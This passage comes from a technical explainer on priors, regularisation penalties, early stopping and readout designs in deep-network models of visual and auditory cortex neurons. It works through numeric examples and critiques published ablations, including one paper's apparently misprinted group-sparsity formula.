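This is ridge regression, and the strength of its L2 penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. *Temporal variability of spectro-temporal receptive fields in the anesthetized auditory cortex* uses the same derivation for auditory neurons. For the 900-weight filter, the noise variance is 4 and the weight variance is 1/900, so the strength is 3,600. With orthonormal inputs, the penalty multiplies each least-squares weight by $P/(P+\alpha) = 1{,}800/5{,}400 = 1/3$, the factor that gave the best prediction.

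The L1 penalty follows from a Laplace distribution, $p(w) \propto e^{-|w|/b}$, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a Gaussian. Its negative logarithm is $|w|/b$, so the objective becomes

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}\sum_j |w_j|$$

With orthonormal inputs, the L1 penalty shrinks every least-squares weight toward zero by the same amount, $\alpha/2P$, and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. The L2 penalty does not set weights to exactly zero because the slope of $w^2$ vanishes as $w$ approaches zero, whereas the slope of $|w|$ keeps a magnitude of one. Weights drawn from a Laplace distribution are almost never exactly zero, but the L1 fit contains zeros because it uses the single most probable set of weights instead of an average over the plausible ones.

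Which penalty gives better predictions depends on the neuron. The table gives the expected FEV for two versions of the 900-weight neuron, again with 1,800 images, a noise variance of 4 and each penalty set to its best strength.

| The neuron's true filter | FEV with L2 | FEV with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 weights from one Gaussian distribution | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 90 weights of equal size, 810 zeros | 0.33 | 0.43 |

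The L2 result is the same in both rows because it depends only on the sum of the squared weights. L1 does better than L2 when the true filter is sparse and worse when it is not.

A loss summed over images grows with their number while the penalty stays the same, so the prior matters less in longer recordings. Many programs instead average the loss, as Klindt and colleagues did in their simulations of linear neurons, and a penalty of fixed strength then has as much influence in a long recording as in a short one. A strength copied from one dataset to another can therefore be far too large or too small.

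### Smoothness

Neither L1 nor L2 depends on where in the image the weights lie. Receptive fields are usually continuous patches, however, so researchers often add a penalty on the Laplacian, which measures how much each weight differs from its neighbours. Cadena and colleagues wrote it for readout weights as

$$R_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j,k}\big(w_{:,:,k} * L\big)_{ij}^2,\qquad L=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&4&-1\\0&-1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

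where $*$ stands for sliding the small matrix $L$ across the weight map of feature $k$. The result is zero wherever a weight equals the average of its four neighbours. Since the penalty is quadratic, it too corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but one in which neighbouring weights are correlated. For patterns much coarser than a pixel, halving the width of the stripes in a filter raises the cost about sixteenfold. The penalty thus pulls a neuron that truly responds to fine stripes towards coarser ones.

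Klindt and colleagues used a version of $L$ that also includes the diagonal neighbours, and applied it to the filters of the core. Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) did the same in *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex*, and made the penalty twice as strong for the first layer, whose filters are larger.

### Group sparsity and a misprinted formula

In Cadena and colleagues' readout from VGG-19, every neuron has a weight map for each of 256 features. A plausible belief is that the neuron uses only a few of these features, without any assumption about how the weights are spread within a map. Group sparsity expresses this by treating each map as a unit:

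$$R_{\text{group}} = \sum_k \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_{ijk}^2}$$

The inner sum runs over the positions $i,j$ and the outer sum over the features $k$. The square root makes the penalty on a map grow in proportion to the overall size of its weights, as the L1 penalty on a single weight does, so whole maps can drop to zero. Without the square root, the expression would be the L2 penalty.

Klindt and colleagues apply group sparsity to the filters of the core. Their text describes it as making filters "pool from only a small set of feature maps in the previous layer". But their printed formula is

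$$\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} W_{ijkl}^2}$$

where $i,j$ are positions within the filter, $k$ the input maps and $l$ the output maps. This groups all the weights that share a position. Taken literally, it would remove positions from the filters of a layer and leave every feature map in use. With 48 input maps, 48 output maps and 3 × 3 filters, it has nine groups of 2,304 weights. The penalty in the text needs the sums the other way round, with 2,304 groups of nine weights, one for each connection between an input map and an output map. Cadena and colleagues' readout formula, which sums over positions inside the root, agrees with the text. The indices in Klindt and colleagues' equation are therefore probably a slip, and anyone who implements the penalty from the equation alone would get a different regulariser.

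The table compares the four penalties on a smooth bump of nine weights, a single weight of 1, and two rearrangements of the bump's weights. The bump has 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 at each of the four sides and 1/16 at each corner, so its weights add up to 1.

| Arrangement | L1 | L2 | Smoothness | Group sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| smooth bump in one feature map | 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
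| the nine weights scattered over one map | 1 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.38 |
| the nine weights in nine different maps | 1 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 1 |

Scattering the weights raises only the smoothness penalty, and distributing them over different maps also raises the group sparsity penalty. The L1 penalty is the same for all four arrangements, so it does not by itself favour a compact receptive field. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports this in artificial networks, where about 80% of the input weights were zero at the highest L1 strength but the remaining input fields were still broad and overlapping. The study ran each strength only once, though the weight patterns had been consistent across seeds in its earlier experiments.

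Park and Pillow (2011), in *Receptive Field Inference with Localized Priors*, showed how much the prior can change an estimated filter. They simulated 2,000 noisy responses from a neuron with a smooth, compact filter of 100 weights, then estimated the filter from the same data in several ways. With ordinary least squares, fast oscillations obscured the filter. L1 gave a few isolated spikes, and a smoothness prior recovered the centre but added false ripples in the tails. The best estimate came from a prior that assumed the filter was confined to one region of space and one range of spatial frequencies. Park and Pillow warn that a wrong prior can make the estimate worse.

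### Early stopping as a penalty

In a linear model, early stopping predicts nearly as well as the best L2 penalty because both methods learn similar shares of each stimulus pattern. Gradient descent from zero weights learns a share $1-e^{-\lambda t/\tau}$ of a pattern with sample variance $\lambda$ by time $t$. With an L2 penalty of strength $a$ on the loss per image, the share is $\lambda/(\lambda+a)$. If training stops at $t/\tau = 1/a$, the shares under early stopping and the L2 penalty are 9.5% and 9.1% for a pattern with $\lambda = a/10$, 63% and 50% for $\lambda = a$, and nearly 100% and 91% for $\lambda = 10a$.

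*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, with this matching, early stopping has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge regression, whatever the features and whenever training stops. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that a well-chosen L2 penalty can be nearly as efficient as any method in its setting, while the best early stopping reaches that benchmark only in degenerate cases. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes early stopping in linear regression as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and fades as training continues.

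A more general result covers other losses, provided they are convex and their curvature is bounded. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an inequality that holds after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ from zero weights, for any comparison weights $u$:

$$\frac{\lVert w_t-u\rVert^2}{2\eta t} + L(w_t) \;\le\; L(u) + \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\eta t}$$

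The right-hand side is an L2-penalised loss with strength $1/(2\eta t)$. Choosing $u$ to minimise it shows that early-stopped weights fit the training data at least as well as this penalty allows, and that they stay near small weights. The result can apply to a readout on fixed features, but not to a network whose core is also being trained, because that network's loss is not convex.

Stopping training early encodes the assumption that the true weights lie close to the starting weights. It also adds to the regularisation from the penalties, so the penalty strengths that a paper lists understate how strongly the model was regularised.

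### Two features that always occur together

In the simulations so far, one prior gave a better prediction than another. The case is harder when models fitted with two different penalties predict equally well on every available image but have different weights.

Suppose a core supplies two features, and feature 2 is 0.9 times feature 1 in all the training images. If the neuron's response equals feature 1, any weights with $w_1 + 0.9\,w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. A penalty so weak that it only breaks ties selects the solution with the smallest penalty among these.

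- The L1 penalty gives (1, 0), at a cost of 1. Putting all the weight on feature 2 would require a weight of 1.11 and so cost more.
- The L2 penalty gives about (0.55, 0.50), at a cost of 0.55, because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

For a stimulus in which the features have the values 1 and −1, the L1 model predicts a response of 1 and the L2 model about 0.06. If the neuron used only feature 2, with a weight of 1.11, its response would be −1.11. All three models agree on every training image and every test image from the same source, so validation scores cannot distinguish them, and a stimulus that breaks the link between the features is needed.

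The L1 solution also depends on the units of the features. In the example it used feature 1 only because that feature varies more and so needs a smaller weight. Cadena and colleagues rescaled all the features to unit variance so that the L1 penalty would not penalise some features more than others. In a network with a trainable core, rescaling also prevents the core from doubling its output while the readout halves its weights, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the predictions. But once the two features in the example have the same variance, they are identical on the training images. L2 then gives each the same weight, while the L1 penalty is the same for every split between them, so the L1 result depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

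Real features rarely match perfectly, but a near match has almost the same effect. If two features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, and a neuron with a noise variance of 4 uses only the first, a model that splits the weight evenly between them loses only 0.005 in FEV. With 1,800 images, the uncertainty in the difference between the two weights is about as large as the distance between the even split and the true solution, so the penalty largely determines which one the fit returns.

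Similar choices arise in hearing, where sound is correlated across neighbouring frequencies and moments. Harper and colleagues fitted linear-nonlinear models with an L1 penalty to neurons in ferret auditory cortex and found many "punctate" receptive fields, little more than a point in time and frequency. L1 tends to produce such shapes because it concentrates the weight on one of several similar inputs. Their small networks covered wider ranges of time and frequency under the same kind of penalty, so the penalty did not force narrow tuning. Each network began with 20 hidden units, of which only one to seven still contributed noticeably to the output after fitting. That number depends partly on the penalty, which shrinks any unit that duplicates another, and on the cutoff for counting a unit as effective, which was 5% of the variance.

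*Eelbrain, a Python toolkit for time-continuous analysis with temporal response functions* compares ridge regression with boosting on simulated EEG (scalp-recorded) responses to sound, for which the true response function is known. Ridge regression followed the true function closely but also gave many non-zero weights where the true function was zero. Boosting, which yields few non-zero weights, mostly avoided these false weights but distorted the peaks.

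### The ablation of Cadena and colleagues

Cadena and colleagues tested the penalties on 166 neurons recorded from macaques, removing one penalty at a time. Their 32-channel electrode array spanned the layers of V1. In each trial, the monkeys kept their eyes on a small target while 29 images appeared over the neurons' receptive fields, each for 60 milliseconds with no blanks in between. The images were 1,450 photographs and four synthetic textures made from each one. The four textures preserved the photograph's statistics over increasingly large regions. The researchers counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after each image appeared.

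This test used the object-recognition network VGG-19 as the core, and the readout used its fifth layer. That layer has 256 feature maps of 10 × 10 positions, so each neuron's readout has roughly 25,600 weights.

| Penalties on the readout | FEV on test images |
|---|---|
| sparsity (L1), smoothness and group sparsity | 0.52 |
| no smoothness | 0.51 |
| no group sparsity | 0.51 |
| no sparsity | 0.49 |
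| none of the three | 0.33 |

Together, the penalties raised FEV by more than half, from 0.33 without them. All the models also stopped training early, which regularised even the one without penalties to some degree. That model would probably have done worse if trained to the end.

The table is much weaker evidence about which penalty matters. When any one penalty was removed, the other two nearly made up for it, and the differences of 0.01 to 0.03 have no error bars. The test of group sparsity is especially weak. The paper reports best strengths of 0.1 for smoothness, 0.01 for L1 sparsity and 0.001 for group sparsity. For any weight map, the root of the summed squares is at most the sum of the absolute values, so at these strengths the group penalty was never more than a tenth of the L1 penalty. Removing it could hardly change the fit, whether or not V1 neurons draw on few features.

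### Reading receptive fields off the weights

Dropping the smoothness penalty lowered FEV by only 0.01 but visibly changed the weight maps. With all three penalties, the maps showed compact, smooth patches. Without the smoothness penalty they were patchy and less compact, and without the sparsity penalty they were smooth but spread over much of the image. With no penalties they looked like noise and did not show where the neuron's receptive field lay. Two researchers could therefore fit the same recording with nearly the same accuracy and publish quite different pictures of how a V1 neuron combines its inputs.

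Cadena and colleagues value the full model partly because its maps are informative about the receptive fields. The position of the patch in a map does come from the data, because the penalties are the same at every position away from the borders. Its compactness and smooth outline are weaker evidence, because the penalties favour these properties and would produce them to some extent for any neuron. Each VGG-19 unit in that layer responds to a region about 0.68 degrees across, so the neuron's receptive field in the model is wider than the patch by that amount.

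The same question arises for the number of features a neuron uses. In the full model, 20 of the 256 feature maps held on average 82% of the summed squared weights. This could mean that V1 neurons combine few features, or that L1 and group sparsity removed features that were redundant for prediction. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity in a simulation with 1,000 neurons of two types, each type with its own filter. Under an L1 penalty on the feature weights, the network learned one filter per type and each neuron's weights picked out one of them, so the weights directly identified the type. But they note that any other pair of filters that could be combined to produce these two would have predicted equally well. The network learned the easily interpreted pair because of the L1 penalty.

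Ecker and colleagues tried to determine whether the L1 penalty caused the sparse feature weights in their model of 6,005 neurons in mouse V1. The model's core had 16 features, each at eight orientations, and most neurons used only one to four of the 16. The researchers removed the penalty from the feature weights but kept it on the spatial masks, the weights that locate each neuron in the image. The test correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27, and they concluded that sparsity is a justified assumption.

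The drop may have another cause. The readout multiplies the mask by the feature weights, so a network can shrink the mask, enlarge the feature weights by the same factor and keep its predictions. If only the mask carries a penalty, this rescaling can make the penalty arbitrarily small, leaving the mask almost unregularised too. The original model did not have this problem because its penalty applied to the product of the mask and the feature weights. A fairer test would have replaced L1 on the feature weights with an L2 penalty of well-chosen strength. Ecker and colleagues' other observation is more convincing. For 11 of the 16 features, more than 90% of the non-zero weights had the same sign, which an L1 penalty cannot produce by itself because it treats positive and negative weights alike.

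### Choosing the strength

Cadena and colleagues used validation data to choose penalty strengths for each neuron from a fixed grid. Ecker and colleagues instead drew the strengths at random and trained 32 networks per architecture, each with its own starting weights. Harper and colleagues needed only one strength for each network, which they chose separately for every neuron by ten-fold cross-validation. An alternative for linear models is empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior that makes the recorded responses most probable, averaged over all possible weights. It needs no validation set and can set many strengths at once. Park and Pillow could compute this average exactly because both their noise and their prior were Gaussian, but an exact calculation is not possible for a deep network.

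Validation works well for choosing a penalty's strength when the goal is prediction. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, fitted a small convolutional model to each of 168 neurons in the cat's visual cortex and tried a range of L2 strengths on its filter. Strengths above the best one lowered accuracy and smoothed the filters too much. L2 has no term linking neighbouring pixels, but it smooths the filters because natural images vary little in fine detail and L2 most strongly shrinks the patterns that vary least.

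The penalty strength that gives the best predictions can still give misleading weights, as the sparse version of the 900-weight neuron shows. Of its weights, 90 are nonzero and 810 are zero, and chance errors in each fitted weight have a standard deviation of 0.047. The table shows what remains of these weights as the L1 penalty gets stronger. The threshold is the amount the penalty subtracts from each weight, in units of that standard deviation.

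| Threshold | FEV | Real weights kept, of 90 | False weights kept, of 810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 80 | 257 |
| 1.3 (best prediction) | 0.43 | 74 | 157 |
| 1.6 | 0.40 | 66 | 89 |
| 2.6 | 0.16 | 32 | 8 |

At the penalty strength that gives the best prediction, two out of three surviving weights are false. A stronger penalty would remove most of them, but it would also shrink the real weights, which hurts prediction more than many small false weights do. To identify which inputs the neuron uses, it is better to accept a stronger penalty and a lower FEV, or to use the penalty only to select weights and then refit them without it.

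The optimum in the table is also flat. Raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.6 changes FEV by 0.03 but cuts the number of false weights by almost half. A noisy validation score can easily favour either threshold, so the apparent number of inputs depends partly on chance. The optimum can be even flatter when many solutions are equivalent. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter from experimental quantum simulator* (2026), a physics study, a classifier's accuracy stayed essentially constant over the whole range of L1 strengths, and the penalty mainly determined which of many equally accurate descriptions the network used.

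Using the same penalty strength for every neuron adds a further distortion. In the Gaussian derivation, the best L2 strength is the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights, so noisier neurons need a stronger penalty. Some recent networks adapt the L1 strength to each neuron. With a shared L1 strength, every neuron has the same threshold, and more weights exceed it by chance in noisier neurons. In the example, doubling the noise variance while keeping the threshold that was best before would raise the number of false weights from 157 to about 290. The noisier neuron would then seem to combine more inputs, even if both neurons computed the same function.

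## Sharing features across neurons and limiting each neuron's weights

A long enough recording can outweigh a penalty. The network's layout can restrict the fit more strictly, by omitting weights or forcing many of them to be equal before training starts. Fitted networks do both. The responses of all the recorded neurons constrain the shared core, and each neuron's readout has few weights of its own. Like penalties, these restrictions rest on assumptions: that neurons share features, that each neuron responds to one part of the image, and that the same computations recur across the visual field. More data cannot correct these assumptions where they are wrong, because the network lacks the weights needed to represent the exceptions.

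### Three readouts for one core

The simplest readout gives each neuron one weight for every feature at every position. Lurz, Bashiri and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex*, compared this design with two that use fewer weights per neuron. If the core produces 64 feature maps of 28 × 56 positions, the map size that *V1T* gives for their core, the simplest readout has 100,352 weights per neuron.

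A fully connected readout then has 64 × 28 × 56 = 100,352 weights per neuron. McIntosh and colleagues used a fully connected readout for the retina. Klindt and colleagues point out that this readout held more than half of the network's weights, even though the populations of neurons were small.

The factorised readout, which Klindt and colleagues proposed instead, builds each weight as a product:

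$$\hat r_n = f\Big(\sum_{k} w_k^{(n)} \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}^{(n)}\,\Phi_{ijk}(x) + b_n\Big)$$

The spatial mask $m^{(n)}$ has one weight per position and represents where the neuron's receptive field lies. The feature weights $w^{(n)}$ represent what the neuron computes there. Together they have 1,568 + 64 = 1,632 weights per neuron. St-Yves and Naselaris independently developed a similar readout for fMRI at about the same time.

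Lurz and colleagues' Gaussian readout replaces the mask with a single point. Each neuron has 64 feature weights, two numbers for its position, four for the shape of a Gaussian distribution around that position, and one constant.

| Readout | Weights per neuron | Total for 7,776 neurons | Images per weight, with 5,000 images | FEV in an idealised case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 100,352 | 780 million | 0.05 | 0.01 |
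| factorised | 1,632 | 12.7 million | 3.1 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian | 71 | 0.55 million | 70 | 0.95 |

The numbers of neurons and images are from the SENSORIUM mouse. The last column extends the 900-weight filter example, with the same noise. It assumes a perfect core with uncorrelated features, the best L2 penalty, and a readout that can represent the neuron exactly. It is only a rough guide for the factorised readout, because the mask and feature weights multiply each other.

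Real readouts can do much better or worse than this. Cadena and colleagues' readout from VGG-19, with about 25,600 weights per neuron, reached an FEV of 0.33 even without penalties. Real features are strongly correlated, so the responses have to determine far fewer than 25,600 independent quantities. The Gaussian readout falls short of 0.95 whenever features at a single point cannot fully represent the neuron's response.

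At each training step, the Gaussian readout draws a position for the neuron from a Gaussian distribution and reads the 64 features there. Training adjusts the distribution's centre and spread. A wide spread lets the network try distant parts of the map early on, and the spread shrinks as the position becomes more certain.

### Finding each neuron's position

In the earlier example, ten neurons shared a 900-weight filter and their positions were already known. In a real recording, the network has to learn each neuron's position from its responses. Klindt and colleagues used simulated neurons to find out how much harder this makes the fitting.

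In the first simulation, up to 1,000 linear neurons had the same filter of 17 × 17 pixels, with a bright centre and a dark surround, at different places in a white-noise image of 48 × 48 pixels. The noise in their responses was like that of a neuron firing one spike per second in a window of 100 milliseconds. The network had a single feature map and a factorised readout. The comparison models were linear regressions fitted to each neuron separately, with no penalty, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty. These regressions received images cropped around each neuron's receptive field, so they did not have to estimate its position.

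Ridge regression needed about 4,000 responses to reach an FEV of around 0.6. A network fitted to ten neurons together was as accurate with less than a quarter of the data. Accuracy rose further with 100 neurons, but the gains were levelling off by 1,000.

Recording more neurons improves the shared filter but does little to improve the masks, which locate each neuron. With only 256 responses per neuron, the network fitted to 1,000 neurons learned a visibly cleaner filter than ridge regression did with 4,096, but its predictions were worse, with an FEV of 0.55 against 0.65. The filter was fitted to all 256,000 responses, while each mask had only its own neuron's 256 to locate that neuron among the 1,024 positions where a 17 × 17 filter fits inside the image. When Klindt and colleagues supplied the true filter and fitted only the masks, predictions were barely better than those of the 1,000-neuron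 network. They estimate that explaining 80% of the variance in such a uniform population takes about 2,000 responses per neuron with 10 neurons, or about 500 with 1,000 neurons, so recording a hundred times as many neurons cuts the recording time by three-quarters.

If the filter moves one pixel left within its window and every mask moves one pixel right, the predictions stay the same. But the window is finite, so a poor starting mask can leave the network with a filter that is cut off on one side. Klindt and colleagues therefore started each mask at the peak of the neuron's spike-triggered average, the average of the stimuli weighted by the neuron's responses.

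The second simulation used nonlinear neurons. The researchers took 1,000 units from VGG-19, 250 from each of four feature maps, and added noise to their responses to natural image patches. A linear-nonlinear model never exceeded an FEV of about 0.2. A network with a fully connected readout did much worse than one with a factorised readout with few images and caught up only with many. A third version fixed each neuron's position in advance from its spike-triggered average, as Batty and colleagues had done for retinal cells. It still did worse with long recordings, probably because the spike-triggered average is a linear method and often misplaces nonlinear neurons.

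With 4,096 images, the fully connected readout also lost accuracy quickly as the number of neuron types increased to 16, while the factorised readout's accuracy stayed roughly the same. Each new type needed another feature map in the core, and each new map added a full set of spatial weights for every neuron in the fully connected readout.

These simulations favour the factorised readout because every simulated neuron responded to one feature at one position. The test on real neurons used Antolík's three recordings from mouse V1. The scores are correlations to average.

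| Model | Scan 1 (103 neurons, 1,800 images) | Scan 2 (55 neurons, 1,260 images) | Scan 3 (102 neurons, 1,800 images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear-nonlinear | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| convolutional, positions fixed in advance | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| convolutional, fully connected readout | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Antolík's network, not convolutional | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
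| convolutional, factorised readout | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With either of the two older readouts, the shared convolutional core predicted worse than Antolík's network, which shares features among neurons but does not repeat them across the image. The advantage of the factorised readout over the fully connected one was largest in the second scan (0.11, against 0.08 and 0.06 in the other two), which had the fewest neurons and images. One would expect this if the factorised readout helps by reducing estimation variance, but three scans are too few to establish that it does.

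Lurz and colleagues addressed the problem of locating neurons directly, with a Gaussian readout that learns only a position for each neuron. The readout can also use retinotopy, the orderly layout in which neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. In this version, a small network shared by all neurons predicts each neuron's position in the image from its place in the cortex, so neurons pool their data about positions as well as features. The network with the Gaussian readout predicted responses in mouse V1 7% better than the previous best network, which had a factorised readout.

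### Cores that transfer to new neurons

If neurons share features, a core trained on some of them should also work for others. Researchers test this by freezing a trained core and fitting only new readouts. Ecker and colleagues left out 20% of their 6,005 neurons when training the core. The test correlation for those neurons was 0.46, against 0.47 for the full model. But all the neurons came from one mouse.

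Lurz and colleagues trained a core on thousands of neurons from several mice and then fitted a readout for a new mouse. This network predicted 12% better than one trained directly on the new mouse, and 33% better than one with a core from VGG-16, an object-recognition network. It needed only 40% of the data to match direct training. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* similarly found, for networks trained on natural video, that when data from a new mouse were limited, a core trained on data pooled from other mice gave better predictions than one trained on that mouse alone.

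Accuracy also depends on how training combines data from different mice. *V1T* adjusted its core only after collecting the errors from all the mice. Adjusting it after each mouse in turn significantly reduced accuracy. The model's developers suspected that the core then failed to learn features that suited all the mice.

### Pooling in auditory cortex

*A convolutional neural network provides a generalizable model of natural sound coding* (Pennington and David, 2023) separated the benefit of pooling neurons from the benefit of a more flexible model. Pennington and David recorded 849 units in primary auditory cortex (A1) and 398 in a secondary area, PEG, while five awake ferrets listened to a large set of natural sounds. Every session used the same sounds, so one network could predict all the neurons from an area at once. The largest networks had about 100,000 parameters, or roughly 120 to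 200 per neuron.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a separate small network to each neuron. They also fitted linear-nonlinear models, both to each neuron separately and with a shared set of filters. The table shows the share of explainable variance that the main models accounted for.

| Model | A1 | PEG |
|---|---|---|
| linear-nonlinear | 31% | 21% |
| a separate network for each neuron | 39% | 28% |
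| one network for all neurons | 47% | 34% |

In A1, about half of the improvement over the linear-nonlinear model came from using a network, and the other half from fitting one network to all the neurons. The linear-nonlinear model gained nothing from shared filters, because it has so few parameters that each neuron's data can determine them, and its errors come mainly from what it cannot represent. Pooling helped the networks because they are more flexible and need more data than one neuron provides. For the same reason, the networks fitted to single neurons had to be smaller. Their accuracy was still rising with size, so Pennington and David expect a large network could work for a single neuron with a long enough recording.

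They also tested transfer between recording sites. They trained the shared layers without any data from one site, then fitted only the output weights for that site's neurons. Accuracy was the same as for a control network whose shared layers had also been trained on those neurons. Shared layers trained on A1 even predicted PEG neurons as well as layers trained on PEG, with median correlations of 0.58 and 0.57. With as little as 10% of the data for the new neurons, the transferred layers did better than a network trained from scratch on the same reduced data, but this advantage disappeared when all the data were available.

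Pennington and David take the transfer result as a sign that the network captures a complete space of sound features for the area. Their own controls do not support so strong a conclusion. The linear-nonlinear model with shared filters transferred to new sites just as well, yet it left more than two-thirds of the explainable variance in A1 unexplained. Successful transfer shows that the new neurons resemble the old ones in whatever the model captures, but gives little information about what the model misses.

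### Rotated copies of each filter

A convolutional core assumes that neurons compute the same thing at different places. V1 neurons also respond to similar patterns at different orientations, so Ecker and colleagues used a rotation-equivariant network, in which every filter has eight copies rotated in steps of 45 degrees. Training adjusts all eight together, so 16 learned filters produce 128 feature maps. In the second layer, an ordinary network with 128 input and 128 output maps needs 16,384 separate filters, while the rotation-equivariant network needs 2,048 and obtains the rest by rotating them and reordering the input maps.

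The rotation-equivariant network reached a test correlation of 0.47 on mouse V1, against 0.42 for the best ordinary network, and generally needed less data. Having fewer weights does not by itself explain the gain. An ordinary network with 45 maps per layer would have about as many second-layer weights as the rotation-equivariant one, and the ordinary networks with 32 and 64 maps reached only 0.39. Tying filters together lets each one learn from neurons of every orientation, whereas removing filters limits what the network can compute.

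A restriction can also be too tight. Klindt and colleagues had required positive feature weights in the readout. When Ecker and colleagues required both the masks and the feature weights to be positive, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.43. If all feature weights are positive, a feature that raises one neuron's response cannot lower another's.

### Rare types of neuron

The training loss adds up the errors of all neurons, so the core learns the features that help predict most of them. Suppose 990 of 1,000 equally noisy neurons use filter A and the other ten use filter B, and the two filters have a correlation of 0.5. If the core has only one feature map, its filter ends up almost identical to A. The ten neurons that use B then have an FEV of about 0.25 however long the recording lasts, while the population average is 0.99.

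A second feature map would solve this, but it would raise the average FEV by less than 0.01, and noise in the validation score could easily hide a gain that small. Even with its own map, filter B would be fitted to only ten neurons' data. Without a penalty, its FEV would be 0.80, as in the earlier example of ten neurons sharing a filter, compared with 0.998 for filter A. A shared core can therefore make rare neurons look like poor examples of a common type, or like noisy neurons.

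The existing tests would not reveal this. Klindt and colleagues gave every simulated type the same number of neurons. Ecker and colleagues settled on 16 features because the average improvement beyond that was small. Transfer tests also usually report averages, and a random set of held-out neurons includes rare types in the same small proportion as the full sample.

Fitting a separate network to each neuron avoids the problem if there are enough data. Du and colleagues found that two convolutional layers were sufficient for mouse V1. They then fitted a "minimodel" to each neuron, which let them make the second layer small without losing accuracy, and similar simplifications worked for monkey V1. They had recorded responses to as many as 65,000 image presentations. Pennington and David had less data and lost eight percentage points when they gave each A1 neuron its own network. The studies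 differ in species, sense and network design, but together they suggest that cortical neurons do not need a large shared set of features for accurate prediction, and that fitting neurons together mainly makes up for short recordings.

### Computations that change across the visual field

If neurons that respond to the upper part of the scene computed something different from those that respond to the lower part, a convolutional core with enough feature maps could still fit both groups, but it would need separate filters for each. Each filter would then learn from only some of the neurons, so the core would need more data than if computations repeated across positions, as convolution assumes.

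The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. *V1T*'s transformer core processes the image in patches and adds a learned signal marking each patch's position, so it can treat positions differently more easily than a convolutional core can. With the same readout, it predicted mouse V1 responses 12.7% better than the convolutional network, partly because it had a better way of including the animal's running and pupil size. When both networks received only the images, a transformer was still 6% better (a correlation of 0.319 against 0.300). *V1T* suggests that location-specific features contribute to the advantage. But the transformer also applies the same weights to every patch and differs from the convolutional network in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

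This comparison also depends on the amount of data. The transformer was ahead with 1,500 images per mouse and kept improving up to 4,500, while the convolutional network levelled off at about 3,500. The developers expect the convolutional network to predict better with 500 images. This fits the usual pattern, in which a strict assumption helps when data are scarce but limits the model when they are plentiful.

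Pennington and David compared networks that model auditory cortex, where sound frequency is the counterpart of position. One network slid small filters along both time and frequency, which assumes that neurons tuned to low and high frequencies compute similar things. Another slid its filters only along time, so each filter kept its own frequency range. The second network was slightly more accurate in A1 and the two were indistinguishable in PEG, so sharing filters across frequency didn't help but did little harm.

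### Receptive fields with several parts

The narrow readouts differ most for neurons that combine information from separate places. Suppose the core supplies two features, A and B, with equal variance and no correlation between features or between places. The table gives the highest FEV each readout could reach with unlimited data.

| What the neuron adds up | Fully connected | Factorised | Gaussian |
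|---|---|---|---|
| A and B at the same place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A at two distant places | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A at one place and B at another | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The factorised mask can cover two places, but it applies equally to all features. In the last row, a mask covering both places would also include B at the first place and A at the second, so this readout can capture at best half of the neuron's input. The Gaussian readout can read from only one point, so it loses half in the second row too. These are worst cases. The loss is smaller when the parts lie close together, because nearby places in natural images are correlated.

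The core can also compensate if its later layers combine A at one place with B at another into a new feature. In Ecker and colleagues' network, each unit of the last layer covers 21 pixels, or about 60 degrees of the mouse's visual field, which is easily enough to include both parts. But only neurons with the same arrangement of parts provide data for learning this feature, so a neuron with an unusual split receptive field has the same problem as a rare type of neuron.

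This may matter more in higher visual areas, where receptive fields are larger and more complex. *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells reveals shape encoding* (2021) fitted macaque V4 neurons with a model that detects curved parts of shapes. Most of the model neurons combined parts at least three-quarters of a receptive field's diameter apart, and the paper calls a single-Gaussian prior "far too limiting". These distances depend partly on the model's assumptions, because the model inferred the receptive fields. A single Gaussian over simple shape parts is also more restrictive than a single point in the output of a deep core, where each point already combines information from a wide area.

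Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, replaced the fixed position with an attention readout for macaque V4. For each image, the network computes how much weight to give every position, so the position a neuron reads from can change with the stimulus. This readout, combined with a core trained on neural data, predicted V4 responses better than earlier models with cores trained on visual tasks. Because both the core and the readout differed from those models, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving up the fixed position.

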